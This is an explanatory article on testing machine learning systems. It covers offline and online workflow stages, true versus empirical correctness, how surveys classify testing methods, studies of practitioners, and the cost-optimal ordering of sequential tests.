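# Testing machine learning systems, from component checks to live deployment

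## What is the idealised testing workflow?

Machine learning testing is the search for faults in systems whose behaviour comes from data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. It borrows most of its vocabulary from ordinary software testing. Developers usually begin with quick checks on data and code, then test the finished model, and finally try the system on real users and monitor it for as long as it runs. *Machine Learning Testing* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019), a survey of research up to mid-2019, contains the standard diagram of this order, captioned "idealised workflow". Later writers have adopted it, often in a sentence or two. For example, *Scalability and Maintainability Challenges and Solutions in Machine Learning* (2025), a literature review, gives the same sequence of prototype, offline test, deployment and online test.

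### The parts of a system and the bugs in them

Suppose a health insurer wants software to approve routine claims without a clerk. It has records of past claims and the clerk's decision on each. Each claim is an *instance*, the facts about it (the amount, the diagnosis, the type of policy) are its *features*, and the clerk's decision is its *label*. The insurer's developers write a *learning program*, the code that builds a model from the data. They usually take the algorithms from a *framework*, a library such as PyTorch, TensorFlow or scikit-learn. Running the program on the past claims produces the *model*, which takes a new claim and returns "approve" or "refer to a clerk".

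The developers split their claims into three sets. They use the *training data* to build the model and the *validation data* to choose the learning algorithm's settings, and they set the *test data* aside until the model is complete. These held-out data stand in for the claims that will arrive next month.

Any of these parts can contain a fault. A clerk may have mislabelled a batch of claims, a developer may have mistyped a line of the learning program, or the framework may compute a function wrongly. Each of these faults can produce the same symptom, a model that refers claims it should approve. Zhang and colleagues therefore define an ML bug broadly, as "any imperfection in a machine learning item" that makes the existing conditions differ from the required ones. ML testing is then any activity designed to reveal such bugs. Besides giving right answers, a model may be required to withstand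 small disturbances in its inputs, treat groups of people alike, or respond within a time limit.

This broad definition helps clear up a confusion over the word "testing". Software engineers use it to mean running a system to reveal its defects. Machine learning researchers usually mean measuring a trained model's performance on held-out data, as Felderer and Ramler (2021) point out in *Quality Assurance for AI-based Systems*. Under the broad definition, measuring performance is one of several ways to look for defects.

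### Offline testing, step by step

Offline testing is done before release, on stored or generated inputs, so it does not affect real users. It begins with requirements analysis, in which developers work out what users expect of the system and plan the tests accordingly. The insurer might require that the model wrongly approve at most one claim in two hundred, and that it do no worse on elderly patients than on others.

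Developers next sample test inputs from the collected data or generate them for a purpose, such as claims with missing fields. These inputs can be more unusual than those in ordinary testing. A developer may test the learning program by giving it a toy training set and examining the resulting model. When the developer is testing a batch of data, the input may be a training program, which is run to check whether the data have some required property.

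Each input needs an *oracle*, which is testers' term for whoever or whatever decides whether the output is right. For a past claim, the clerk's label can serve. A made-up claim has no label until a person supplies one, and companies often pay labelling firms for that work. Sometimes a rule can serve instead. For example, a tester who does not know the right decision on a claim can still require that the decision stay the same when only the claimant's name changes. Finding an oracle is a fundamental difficulty, because people often build such models to answer questions that nobody has answered yet.

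To execute the tests, developers build a model if the tests are training data, or run a finished model if they are test data, and then check the results against the oracle. Next, they evaluate the tests themselves, because even a very poor model could pass a test set made up entirely of small, simple claims. Measures of *test adequacy* are meant to show how thoroughly a set of tests exercises a system, and so how likely the tests are to expose faults.

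When an output fails the check, the developers write a bug report that lets them reproduce the fault and find its source. They grade the bug by severity, assign it to someone and repair it. They then run regression tests to confirm that the repair solved the reported problem and introduced no new ones. Retraining a learned model to fix one kind of claim can shift its decisions on other kinds. If a round of tests reveals no bugs, offline testing ends and the developers deploy the model.

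Taken literally, the last rule, "no bugs", would prevent almost every model from being deployed. Felderer and Ramler observe that a system with 99% accuracy fails about once in a hundred runs, whereas conventional testing treats any departure from the expected output as a defect to fix. So the team has to decide during requirements analysis how many errors it will accept, and write that limit down so that it knows when to stop testing. "No bugs" then means no more errors than that limit.

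### Online testing

Online testing starts after release, when people are using the system. Zhang and colleagues give three reasons for it. Test data usually don't fully represent future data. Offline tests may be unable to detect some problems that affect the live application, such as lost data and delayed calls. Offline tests also can't measure business metrics such as click-through rate or reading time, which depend on how users behave with the live system.

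The workflow includes several methods here. *Runtime monitoring* continually checks whether the running system still meets its requirements. An *A/B test* randomly splits users into two groups, gives one the new model and the other the old, and compares the results. A *multi-armed bandit*, as the survey describes it, begins as a short A/B test and then shifts more resources to whichever model did best.

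### True and empirical correctness

Behind both halves of the workflow lies a quantity that nobody can observe directly. Let *D* be the distribution of future data, *x* an item drawn from it, *h(x)* the model's answer and *c(x)* the true answer. Zhang and colleagues define the correctness of the model as

E(h) = Pr<sub>x∼D</sub> [ h(x) = c(x) ]

In words, E(h) is the probability that the model gets an item right when the item comes from the stream that the model will meet in use. Those items have not arrived yet, so developers compute a substitute from *m* test items *x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x*<sub>m</sub> with labels *y*<sub>1</sub>, …, *y*<sub>m</sub>. This is the empirical correctness:

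Ê(h) = (1/m) · Σ<sub>i</sub> 𝕀( h(x<sub>i</sub>) = y<sub>i</sub> )

The symbol 𝕀 equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 when it is false, so the formula divides the number of right answers by *m*. If the model's answers match the clerk's on 940 of 1,000 held-out claims, its empirical correctness is 0.94.

The score of 0.94 may differ from E(h) for several reasons. Chance alone can move a score on 1,000 items by about a percentage point. Adding items reduces this error but not the others. The definition treats the test items as a sample from *D*, but *D* is the distribution of *future* data and every stored claim comes from the past. If fraudsters change their methods, next year's claims will follow a different distribution. The labels can also be wrong, since *y*<sub>i</sub> is only what a clerk wrote. In some systems, the model's outputs also affect the data it receives next.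 When a driving model steers a little too far left, the next camera image shows the road from a little too far left. *D* then depends on *h*, and images recorded while a human drives may not be representative of it.

Much of the work testers do after computing a score on held-out data aims to estimate the difference between E(h) and Ê(h), or to estimate E(h) with methods that are more direct but take more resources.

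### How this differs from testing ordinary software

The survey compares machine learning testing with ordinary software testing on seven points. One, as noted above, is that machine learning systems can have faults in their data as well as their code. Another is that ordinary code behaves the same way as long as its requirements stay fixed, while a model's behaviour may change whenever its developers update the training data, so earlier test results can go out of date.

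False alarms, which are rare in ordinary testing, are common in ML testing, mainly because reliable oracles are hard to get. If the clerk was wrong and the model was right, the test reports a bug that does not exist. Adequacy is also harder to judge. Programmers have long measured what share of a program's lines their tests execute, but one randomly chosen input can execute all the code of a neural network, because the decision logic is in numbers set during training. In their 2019 comparison, Zhang and colleagues listed the adequacy criteria for ML testing as "unknown". Data scientists and algorithm designers also act as testers, along with developers.

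Still, much of conventional software testing applies to AI systems. In November 2025, the international standards body ISO published a technical specification on applying its existing software-testing standards to them (ISO, 2025). Under the specification, testers choose techniques according to the risks a system poses rather than following a fixed sequence.

### Two meanings of "online"

Papers use "online testing" in two different senses. Zhang and colleagues separate offline from online testing at the point of release, and writers on web products and language models mostly do the same. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), on language-model applications, classes unit tests and sets of reference examples as offline, and production monitoring and A/B tests as online. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) also uses "online" for assessment on live traffic.

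Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021), in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, reprint the same workflow figure but define offline and online testing differently. They study neural networks that steer cars. Offline, a network receives a fixed series of images, and the testers measure how far its steering angles fall from the correct ones. Online, the network runs inside a driving simulator. The simulator produces an image, the network returns an angle, the simulator moves the car, and the next image shows the view from the new position. Engineers call this arrangement a *closed loop*. It requires no release and no users, and most such work relies on simulators because trials on real roads are slow, costly and often dangerous. The two modes often gave conflicting results in their experiments, so the distinction is worth naming. Felderer and Ramler combine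 the two definitions by dividing offline from online at deployment but allowing the online environment to be "real or virtual".

From here on, *online testing* means testing on live use after release. *Closed-loop tests* are tests in which the model's outputs change its next inputs, even if they go by another name elsewhere. A simulator run before release is therefore both a closed-loop test and an offline one.

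### Five stages

The workflow's two halves are too broad for comparing what different tests can establish, since "offline" covers both a check for missing values and a week of simulated driving. Dividing the workflow into five stages separates such tests.

| Stage | What the testers run | Inputs | Effect on real users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Component tests | Checks on the data, the learning program or the framework | Stored data, toy data sets | None |
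| 2. Tests of the trained model | The finished model by itself | Held-out or generated examples | None |
| 3. Closed-loop and simulated tests | The model inside a larger system | Inputs that depend on the model's earlier outputs, usually from a simulator | None |
| 4. Real inputs and live experiments | A new version beside, or in place of, the current one | Recorded or live inputs from real use | None at first, then some |
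| 5. Monitoring | The released system | All live use | All users |

The fourth stage covers the period before and after the release of a new version (the *candidate*) to replace the current one (the *incumbent*). Testers can *replay* recorded inputs through the candidate, or use *shadow running*, in which the candidate processes live inputs while users see only the incumbent's outputs. Neither method affects anyone. A *canary release* gives a small share of real traffic to the candidate, which testers can withdraw, and an A/B test exposes users to the candidate to measure its effect.

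Version 2.0 of the AI syllabus from ISTQB, a body that certifies software testers, divides testing differently, with one heading for input data testing and another for model testing, which covers everything from adversarial inputs to A/B tests. This grouping may suit a curriculum, but it is awkward for judging evidence because it combines evidence about the model, from adversarial inputs, with evidence about the people using it, from A/B tests.

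### In what sense the workflow is idealised

The figure shows a project with clear requirements that passes through the steps in order. Real projects skip steps, repeat them and run several at once.

Companies often skip the first step, specifying requirements. *AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu et al., 2026) surveyed 27 companies with AI products and found that 25.9% had no explicit evaluation criteria. In 70.4%, developers did the testing as a side task. Where requirements existed, they tended to be loosely worded business descriptions that left much unstated. Unsurprisingly, 63% of the companies had little confidence that updates to their models improved the product.

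Other teams leave out most of the second stage. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams that had deployed agents, programs in which a language model uses tools to carry out a task over several steps. Three quarters of the teams worked without a benchmark, meaning a curated set of tasks with expected outputs, and relied on A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring. Some had good reasons. Teams in regulated fields had no public data and needed months to collect and label their own. Others built versions for each client that differed too much for a common test set to make sense.

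These teams still used checks. In the survey that Pan and colleagues ran alongside the interviews, 74% of those who answered the question on evaluation methods had people verify the outputs, and 68% of the agents took at most ten steps before a person stepped in. The sample leans towards the researchers' own networks and towards successful deployments, so the percentages may not hold for the whole industry. But they suggest that a team can manage without offline tests because a human reader catches the errors.

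Coverage is uneven among teams that test offline. *Towards Evaluation Engineering* (2026) examined evaluation harnesses, the software that runs models through benchmarks, and found that 91.2% supported stored inputs with reference answers. Only 8.8% could raise an alert when a new run scored worse than an earlier one, a minimum requirement for regression testing. In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, Dai and Shin (2026) looked at 157 open-source agent projects and found that most checks concerned basic functions and limits on high-risk actions. They argue for tests of the whole workflow that combine untrusted inputs, tools and stored state.

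*It Comes in Notebooks* (Shome, Cruz and colleagues, 2026), which reports 13 interviews with practitioners in Europe, gives the best examples of stages repeating and overlapping. Data checks, nominally the first stage, keep running in production, and one engineer wrote them to halt the whole pipeline when data quality fell too low. Another team tested its model on a few popular regions first, then on a country, then on a continent. A practitioner who worked on insurance claims tested much as the imaginary insurer above would, splitting the data before release by policy level, amount and disease to find claims that the model handled badly. After release, an alert fired when the model approved fewer claims than usual.

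Information also flows from later stages back to earlier ones. One of these teams tagged the web traffic that no model had served and retrained on it, so that the old model's choices would not influence the new model's training data. Several of the agent teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed started with a small set of reference questions and kept adding to it from users' conversations, so the last stage supplied tests for the second.

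Teams sometimes add a stage only after an accident shows they need it. An interviewee told Shome and colleagues about a changed database query that raised no error and could have cost close to millions of euros; the team set up automatic alerts afterwards. Thirteen interviews are too few to show how common this is, but practitioners, including those who had put serious work into testing before release, agreed that nothing done at that stage replaces a trial in production.

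How much of the workflow a team can safely skip depends on how much harm an error could do. Felderer and Ramler remark that "testing in production" is close to a contradiction in terms for systems that can injure people. A team whose agent drafts reports for an engineer to review can keep learning from its users after release, but the maker of a self-driving car has to find most of the serious faults before the car drives in traffic.

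## How do surveys organise testing methods, and what do they leave out?

Researchers have published hundreds of methods for individual steps of this workflow. A developer looking for one will probably begin with a survey, and surveys sort the methods in quite different ways. The five main surveys include only papers collected before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so they are better guides to how researchers think about testing than to the newest tools.

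### The 144 papers

Zhang and colleagues gathered their papers in three rounds. They first ran 81 keyword searches on Google Scholar, a computer science bibliography and a preprint server, pairing terms such as "deep learning" or "fairness" with "test" or "bug", and found 50 papers. They then followed up the references in each paper until they found nothing new, which added 59 (this is called snowballing). Finally, they emailed each paper's authors to ask whether the survey described their work correctly and had missed anything. More than 50 people replied, and the team added another 35 papers. The keyword searches had found only about a third of the final collection, partly because researchers in different fields use different words for testing.

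The survey sorts these papers in four ways: by the property under test (such as correctness or fairness), by component (data, learning program or framework), by workflow step and by application. One paper can appear under several headings, so a reader may find a paper on the robustness of translation systems under either translation or robustness.

About 120 of the 144 papers in the collection deal with supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, as the insurer's does. Only three deal with unsupervised learning, which uses data without labels, and one with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards for its actions. Ninety-three papers test correctness or robustness, and only a few test interpretability, privacy or efficiency.

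Research is similarly uneven across the testing workflow. Zhang and colleagues found that it centred on offline testing, and they discuss requirements analysis, regression testing and online testing mainly as opportunities for future work. Some of this gap may come from their search method. In *Testing machine learning based systems*, Riccio, Jahangirova and colleagues (2020) counted five papers on regression testing and eight on monitoring deployed systems, using a search run less than three months before Zhang's. The 81 searches by Zhang and colleagues also had no separate term for monitoring or live experiments, so the low count is weak evidence about how much monitoring or live experimentation companies do.

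Zhang and colleagues left out papers on accuracy, precision and cross-validation because they considered these topics already thoroughly studied. That is reasonable for a survey of new methods, but it means that the most familiar test, scoring a model on held-out data, hardly appears in the survey's counts.

### Five ways to file one method

In *On Testing Machine Learning Programs*, Ben Braiek and Khomh start from the defect, asking whether it lies in the data or the model and whether it is a conceptual or an implementation error. Training the insurer's model on claims that don't represent its customers is a conceptual error, while code that swaps two columns when preparing the claims contains an implementation error. This approach suits a developer who already has a bad result and wants to know where to look. The search can be long, because Ben Braiek and Khomh count *n* × *m* possible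 fault locations when there are *n* possible faults in the data and *m* in the model, and coding mistakes add more.

Riccio and colleagues produced a systematic mapping, a kind of review that counts and classifies studies more than it judges them. They answered 33 questions about each of 70 papers and found eleven problems that researchers were trying to solve. Thirteen papers addressed oracles and 12 addressed test adequacy, but only two addressed data quality. Riccio and colleagues also recorded the level of each test. Input tests check only the data, model tests check a trained model alone, integration tests check how several components interact, and system tests run the whole product. Model tests made up 64% of the papers, system tests 27% and input tests 7%, while only one paper tested integration.

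*Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) is for people who must justify using a model where errors can injure someone. They need an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its purpose. The survey therefore follows the life cycle through data management, model learning, model verification and deployment, and lists the qualities that evidence from each stage should have. Evidence from verification, for instance, should cover all the requirements, relate to conditions the system will really meet, and make sense to the people who rely on it. Most of the verification methods in the survey help with coverage, but few help with the other two.

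*A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) divides 181 papers into tests of single modules, such as perception or planning, and tests of the whole system. System-level work made up 54% of the papers, twice the share that Riccio and colleagues found across machine learning generally, probably because driving researchers have simulators that can run a complete car. Perception was by far the most studied module, with 22% of all the papers.

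DeepTest, which Tian and colleagues published in 2018 to test neural networks that steer cars, shows how much these schemes differ. The tool alters photographs of the road in nine ways, such as adding rain or fog, changing the brightness or rotating the picture. Because nobody has labelled the altered pictures with the right steering angle, DeepTest relies on a metamorphic relation, the testers' term for a rule like the insurer's about changing the claimant's name. Here the rule is that the angle should stay roughly the same when fog appears. The tool searches for alterations that raise neuron coverage, the share of the network's units that the tests activate. It found more than 1,000 erroneous behaviours.

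| Survey | Main divisions | Where DeepTest belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Property, component, workflow step, application | Generating test inputs; also metamorphic relations as oracles |
| Ben Braiek and Khomh | Data or model; conceptual or implementation error | Conceptual errors in models, among tests that look inside the network |
| Riccio and colleagues | Problem addressed, level of testing | Realism of test inputs; model level |
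| Ashmore and colleagues | Life-cycle stage, quality of the evidence | Model verification; evidence relevant to real conditions |
| Tang and colleagues | Single module or whole system | By their definitions, the end-to-end module, which turns sensor data directly into driving commands |

All of these placements are defensible, but some would mislead a reader in a hurry. Ben Braiek and Khomh discuss metamorphic testing in general under implementation errors. They put DeepTest elsewhere because it is used to find faults in what the network has learned, on the assumption that the code is correct. Someone who looked up metamorphic testing in their survey could easily miss DeepTest, one of the method's best-known uses.

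An engineer at a car company would want to know whether a network that passes DeepTest will keep a car in its lane. The label "model level" helps most here, because it means that the tool tests the network without the rest of the car. But the engineer can't learn from any of the five placings how often a wrong steering angle on a foggy photograph leads to a wrong turn on a foggy road.

### What practitioners test

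Published methods may not reflect what developers do. To find out which tests developers write, Openja, Khomh and colleagues (2023), in *An empirical study of testing machine learning in the wild*, read the test code of 11 open-source projects by hand, covering computer vision, language, recommendation and general application platforms. They sorted what they found into 15 categories of strategy and 13 types of test.

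Many of the common strategies come from ordinary programming. In negative testing, a developer gives a program invalid input and checks that it reports the error properly. Another common strategy, oracle approximation, allows for randomness and rounding in training. A test passes if the computed value matches the expected one to, say, three decimal places, whereas a conventional test requires the values to be equal.

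The projects tested 17 properties between them, but only 20% to 30% of these frequently, including consistency, correctness and efficiency. Zhang and colleagues found very few research papers on efficiency, but developers evidently care whether a model runs fast enough. Fairness was uncommon in both the papers and the projects. Tests of bias and fairness came to 6% in recommendation projects and 3.9% in computer vision projects, and tests of security and privacy came to at most 2%.

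Openja and colleagues also found that tests clustered around feature engineering (preparing the inputs that the model learns from) and model training. Part of this pattern may arise because they looked in repositories, which hold tests saved as code with the project. Alerts on a live service or A/B tests on customers would usually leave no trace there. The percentages are also rough because the study covered 11 projects.

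In *From Research to Practice*, Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026) showed research to the people it was meant to help, working with 21 practitioners at a long-established car company. Four of the practitioners proposed 12 questions about testing self-driving systems. Five people, only one of whom had helped write the questions, rated them from one to five. The two questions that tied for the highest rating, 4.40, both concerned end-to-end systems, in which one network does the work of several separate modules. The practitioners wanted to know how this design should change their approach to testing, and how they could argue that they had tested such a system completely.

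The researchers' first search, with terms close to these questions, found little. A broader one returned 1,389 papers, of which they kept 17. Sixteen of these propose ways to generate dangerous traffic situations in which to test a car, and only one deals with completeness, or how to tell when to stop looking for more situations.

The practitioners thought most of the 17 methods were relevant. They liked a method that calculates the hardest situations a car could still handle, given its braking distance and speed, because differences between systems show most clearly near that limit. They took seriously a paper that confused the car with a printed patch on a pedestrian's clothes, because they had seen clothing colours make a system miss a pedestrian. They doubted the value of a method that alters individual pixels, because a real camera might never record such an image.

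Other methods appealed to them but would not fit their tools. The company stores many of its test scenarios as recordings that engineers cannot freely modify, which rules out techniques that change a scenario thousands of times. Several methods also chain together so many models and programs that installing them would be a substantial project. These views come from one company and the ratings from five people, but a review of published papers alone would be unlikely to uncover such obstacles.

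### Language models

Writers on language models do not share a single scheme. Some still divide testing into before and after release, as *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* does. In *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, Zhou (2026) argues that earlier work on testing mostly concerns classifiers and perception models and offers little help with conversational products. Zhou's framework, which is one author's proposal and not a survey, sorts tests into six categories of risk: factual errors, harmful or out-of-scope advice, leaks of private data, bias, instability after changes, and deliberate misuse.

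Zhou applies the framework to an assistant that answers questions about a clinical research platform. If a user asks it to recommend a treatment, the assistant should refuse, even if it could give a medically correct answer. An accuracy test would pass that answer, but Zhou's framework counts it as a failure because the assistant has gone beyond its approved purpose.

Each category of risk leads to its own tests, which apply at three layers of the product: the guardrails that filter inputs and outputs, the software that manages the language model, and the surrounding application. Tests can still be divided into offline and online, but this division is now secondary because a single risk may require both. For example, instability can arise without any change to the product's own code. The company that supplies the model may replace it with a new version, or someone may update the documents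 from which the assistant draws its answers, and either change can alter the assistant's behaviour. Developers therefore need regression tests before each planned change and monitoring after release to detect unplanned ones.

Zhou also cites a review by Myllyaho and colleagues that groups methods by type of trial: evaluation on curated data, simulation, prospective trials, and expert assessment. This grouping is closer to a sequence of stages than any of the five schemes above, but developers cannot determine from it alone how far to trust each type of trial.

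### Costs, and what one stage predicts about the next

A developer planning a test programme needs to know how much time and money each stage will take. Riccio and colleagues list cost among their eleven problems, yet only eight of their 70 papers state how long the experiments took. The reported times range from half an hour to 50 hours, with an average of 16.4, and exclude expenses that may be larger, such as paying people to label data or building a simulator. Only 26 of the papers compare their method with another. A team could therefore learn from this literature that a method exists, but rarely whether it would find more faults than a cheaper one.

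There is even less information about how well one stage of testing predicts the next. Riccio and colleagues point out that a single wrong steering angle may do no harm if the rest of the car compensates, or may start a chain of errors that ends in a crash. They conclude that it is often unclear whether the faults researchers report are real faults. Ashmore and colleagues saw no basis for telling developers what level of coverage to reach, because nobody had demonstrated the practical benefit of reaching a particular level.

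Tang and colleagues are a partial exception, because part of their survey covers the differences between simulated and real driving. The practitioners who worked with Song and colleagues wanted more on this subject. They rated the question of how to check that a simulation is credible at 4.20, behind only two questions that tied for first, but Song and colleagues' review covered only those two.

A survey can report only comparisons that someone has made, so better classification would not fill these gaps. Riccio and colleagues assigned each of the 70 papers they surveyed to a single level of testing. To learn how well a result at one level predicts the result at the next, researchers have to test the same models at both levels, as Ul Haq and colleagues did with steering networks.

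## Why are the cheap tests run first?

Early tests are usually quicker and less risky than later ones, which gives developers a reason to keep to the usual order of stages even where nobody has measured how well one stage predicts the next. A check for missing values in the insurer's claims takes seconds, while an A/B test can take weeks and harms some claimants if the new model is bad. When either could rule out a model, it makes sense to run the check first. Around 1960, industrial engineers worked out an exact rule for ordering tests, which does not always put the cheapest test first.

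### What a test costs

*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* gives rough figures for the cost and time of grading 1,000 language model outputs. Checking for an exact match with a stored answer costs about a cent and takes seconds. Using a second language model as a judge costs $10 to $50 and takes hours, and human graders cost $1,000 or more and take days. However, exact matching only works for tasks with one acceptable wording.

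Computing can be the largest expense when a test involves training a model. *What training a world-class LLM looks like* reports that trial runs and debugging for SmolLM3, Hugging Face's language model, took over 160,000 hours of GPU time. This cost more than half as much as the final training run.

Engineers' time is harder to assign to a single test. The time needed to build a simulator matters when a team decides whether to have one. Once the simulator exists, only the cost of one more run matters for deciding when to use it.

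Tests also take time, and users keep encountering the old model's faults while the team waits for results. A live test can harm the people exposed to it, who usually had no choice about taking part.

### The test pyramid

Software developers often draw the relation between cost and testing as a pyramid. *Reframing the Test Pyramid for Digitally Transformed Organizations* (Radziwill and Freeman, 2020) traces the pyramid to a 1990 work by Rouchon on composite aircraft structures. Rouchon's pyramid had materials at the bottom, combinations of parts above them and entire systems at the top. Mike Cohn's 2009 book *Succeeding with Agile* popularized the idea in software.

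In the software version, the base is made up of unit tests, which each run one small piece of code. Unit tests account for about 70% of the testing effort, tests of several pieces together for 20%, and tests of the whole product through its user interface for the last 10%. Unit tests are fast and show which piece is at fault. Tests through the interface are slow and hard to maintain, and when one fails, developers may have to search the entire system for the cause.

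Many companies have the pyramid upside down, with few unit tests, many user interface tests and even more manual testing. Testers call this the ice cream cone. It often arises because managers want to see the whole product working, which a unit test can't show them. Some critics dispute the pyramid itself. They argue that if a product consists of many tiny services, most of the testing should concern how they interact, so the middle layer should be the largest.

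The pyramid is even harder to apply to machine learning, because developers can't easily divide a trained model into units. They can test a function that reads a diagnosis code, but they can't test a single number inside a neural network, because there is no correct value to compare it with. Radziwill and Freeman therefore propose a pyramid with levels for data, for pipelines and models, for services and for interfaces, with unit tests at every level. They have not validated it empirically, but they support it with the example of an insurance company that had to set priorities for testing in April 2020. Its staff rated the failures in six business processes by severity, frequency and ease of detection. They predicted in a workshop that more tests of data and pipelines would reduce the risk substantially, but the reduction was not measured.

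The pyramid is advice on how many tests of each kind to write. To decide which to run first, a team also needs to know how often each test rejects something.

### The least-cost order

Suppose a candidate must pass *n* tests before release, and testing stops at the first failure. Test *i* costs *c*<sub>i</sub> and rejects the candidate with probability *q*<sub>i</sub>, whatever the other tests find. The team always pays for the first test, pays for the second only if the candidate passes the first, and so on. The expected cost is

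C = c<sub>1</sub> + (1 − q<sub>1</sub>)c<sub>2</sub> + (1 − q<sub>1</sub>)(1 − q<sub>2</sub>)c<sub>3</sub> + …

According to Grieshop's *An Analysis of the System Effectiveness of a Sequential Manpower Training Model* (1972), H. Walter Price published this formula in 1959 for inspecting goods. Price found the cheapest order by calculating C for every possible order, which takes more than 3.6 million calculations for ten tests. A year later, L. G. Mitten proved that running the tests from the smallest *c*/*q* to the largest minimizes C. This ratio is the average cost per rejection, so a test that costs 5 and rejects 30% of candidates costs 16.7 per rejection.

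A short argument shows why this works. Take two neighbouring tests, *i* and *j*, and let *P* be the probability that a candidate gets as far as the first of them. The expected cost of the pair is

- with *i* first: P[c<sub>i</sub> + (1 − q<sub>i</sub>)c<sub>j</sub>]
- with *j* first: P[c<sub>j</sub> + (1 − q<sub>j</sub>)c<sub>i</sub>]

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves P(c<sub>i</sub>q<sub>j</sub> − c<sub>j</sub>q<sub>i</sub>). This is negative, so *i* should go first, exactly when c<sub>i</sub>/q<sub>i</sub> is smaller than c<sub>j</sub>/q<sub>j</sub>. Swapping the two doesn't affect the rest of the sequence, because earlier tests have already happened and a candidate reaches the later ones only by passing both *i* and *j*, which is equally likely in either order. Any sequence that isn't sorted by increasing ratio contains a neighbouring pair in the wrong order, and swapping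 that pair saves money. Repeated swaps end in the sorted sequence, so no other sequence is cheaper.

Here is an invented example, for a company that makes driver-assistance software:

| Test | Cost | Share rejected | c/q | Chance that the test is needed | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data check | 1 | 10% | 10 | 100% | 1 |
| Score on held-out data | 5 | 30% | 16.7 | 90% | 4.5 |
| Simulator | 100 | 40% | 250 | 63% | 63 |
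| Live trial | 1,000 | 70% | 1,429 | 37.8% | 378 |

The total expected cost is 446.5, compared with about 1,031 in reverse order. Nearly all of the saving comes from putting the live trial last. Even with the other three tests in the worst possible order before it, the total is only 481.4, so rough estimates of the rejection rates are good enough here.

Only 11.3% of candidates pass all four tests. If the company replaces each failure with a new candidate that has the same chances, it needs about 8.8 attempts per release. Testing then costs about 3,937 per release in the best order and 9,092 in the reverse order. Grieshop used the same kind of measure, the expected cost per successful trainee, for US Army basic training.

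A fifth test that costs 5 but rejects only 1% of candidates would have a ratio of 500, so it would belong after the simulator, even though the simulator costs twenty times as much. Running it there would reduce the total slightly, to 444.6, because it would occasionally save the company a live trial. Running it first would raise the total to 447.0, which is worse than not running it at all.

A similar ratio applies after a system has failed. *A Comparison of Decision Analysis and Expert Rules for Sequential Diagnosis* (2013) considers failures caused by exactly one faulty component. The cheapest search starts with the component that has the lowest ratio of testing cost to probability of being faulty. The insurer's developers could use this to decide whether to check the labels, the learning program or the framework first when a model is bad.

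### Where the assumptions fail

The rule still requires every candidate to pass every test, even if it does well in the early ones, because the stages find different faults. Boehm and Basili (2001), in *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List*, report that peer reviews catch a median of about 60% of defects in ordinary software, but that reviews, analysis tools and tests each catch different classes of defects. For example, reviewers often miss timing faults, which show up only when the program runs.

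*The Cost and Benefits of Static Analysis During Development* (2020) examines one cheap check, a tool that looks for faults in code without running it. In 14 projects at one organisation, the tool removed 38% of the defects present when it was used. The number left after all testing fell from 1.9 to 1.2 per thousand lines of code. This is a worthwhile gain, but the tool could not remove most of the remaining defects.

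The rule also assumes that the tests' results are independent, which is rarely true of tests on the same model. If two cheap tests reject exactly the same candidates, each has a low ratio and goes near the front, but the second costs money and rejects nothing. A team can avoid most of this waste by measuring each test's rejection rate only among candidates that passed the tests before it. Ünlüyurt (2025) reports in *Sequential testing problem*, a review of two decades of research, that finding the best order becomes NP-complete when results can depend on each other in any way, meaning that nobody knows a fast method that always finds it. A known method guarantees a cost within four times the minimum. With four or five stages, a computer could try every order, but few teams have tested enough candidates to know how the results depend on each other.

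Even the rejection rates of individual tests are often guesses. *Distributionally Robust k-of-n Sequential Testing* (2026) deals with this by planning for the worst case. When all tests cost the same, running them in descending order of their lowest plausible rejection rates keeps the worst-case expected cost within twice the minimum. Tests can also cost less together than separately, for example when a second test uses a simulator that the team has already set up for the first. *Sequential Testing with Subadditive Costs* (2025) studies tests like these.

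Early tests can also reject good candidates. A coin toss costs almost nothing and rejects half of all models, so ranking tests by their ratio of cost to rejection rate would put it first. If a candidate must pass every test and the results are independent, a good model has the same chance of passing in any order, so moving the coin toss later would not help. The remedy for an inaccurate test is to improve its accuracy or to let it raise a warning without blocking the release. Reller, in a thesis on testing under error, added the expected cost of stopping on a false alarm to the cost of the tests. Software teams will find the cost of a false alarm hard to estimate, because they seldom learn how a rejected model would have done with real users.

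Harm to users is the most serious omission. A canary release on a website may cost very little. If it cost 2 units in the example above and still rejected 70% of candidates, its ratio would be 2.9, and the company would save money by trying every unchecked model on the public first. The company could add a price for harm to the cost of the test, but for a driving system that would mean putting a price on deaths and injuries and accepting a live trial whenever the calculation favored one.

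A safer approach is to require every candidate to pass in simulation before it goes on the road. Researchers call this a precedence constraint, and the team then looks for the cheapest order that the constraint allows. Other constraints are logical. For example, a team can't score a model before training it. Training is like a very expensive test that rejects nothing, so any check that can run before training should do so.

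### Do defects cost more to fix later?

Developers often give a different argument for early testing, that a defect becomes many times more expensive to fix the longer it remains. Barry Boehm reported the effect in 1976 and popularised it in *Software Engineering Economics* (1981), with data from large systems at IBM, TRW, GTE and Bell Labs. Twenty years later, Boehm and Basili wrote that fixing a problem after delivery is "often 100 times more expensive" than fixing it during requirements and design. They added "often" because the ratio for small, noncritical systems was nearer 5 to 1.

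Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, looked for evidence that later fixes cost more. Nearly every citation led back to Boehm's book or related work. They found nine sources with real project data, but could no longer obtain the data to check many of them. One table said to list nine studies of the effect contained only one based on actual projects, and several of the others were made-up examples. Another popular set of figures puts the cost of a fix at 1 unit during design, 6.5 just before testing, 15 during testing and 60 to 100 after release. *Rubric*, an online note on the claim, traces these figures to IBM course notes from 1981, and there is little evidence that the institute named on them ever existed.

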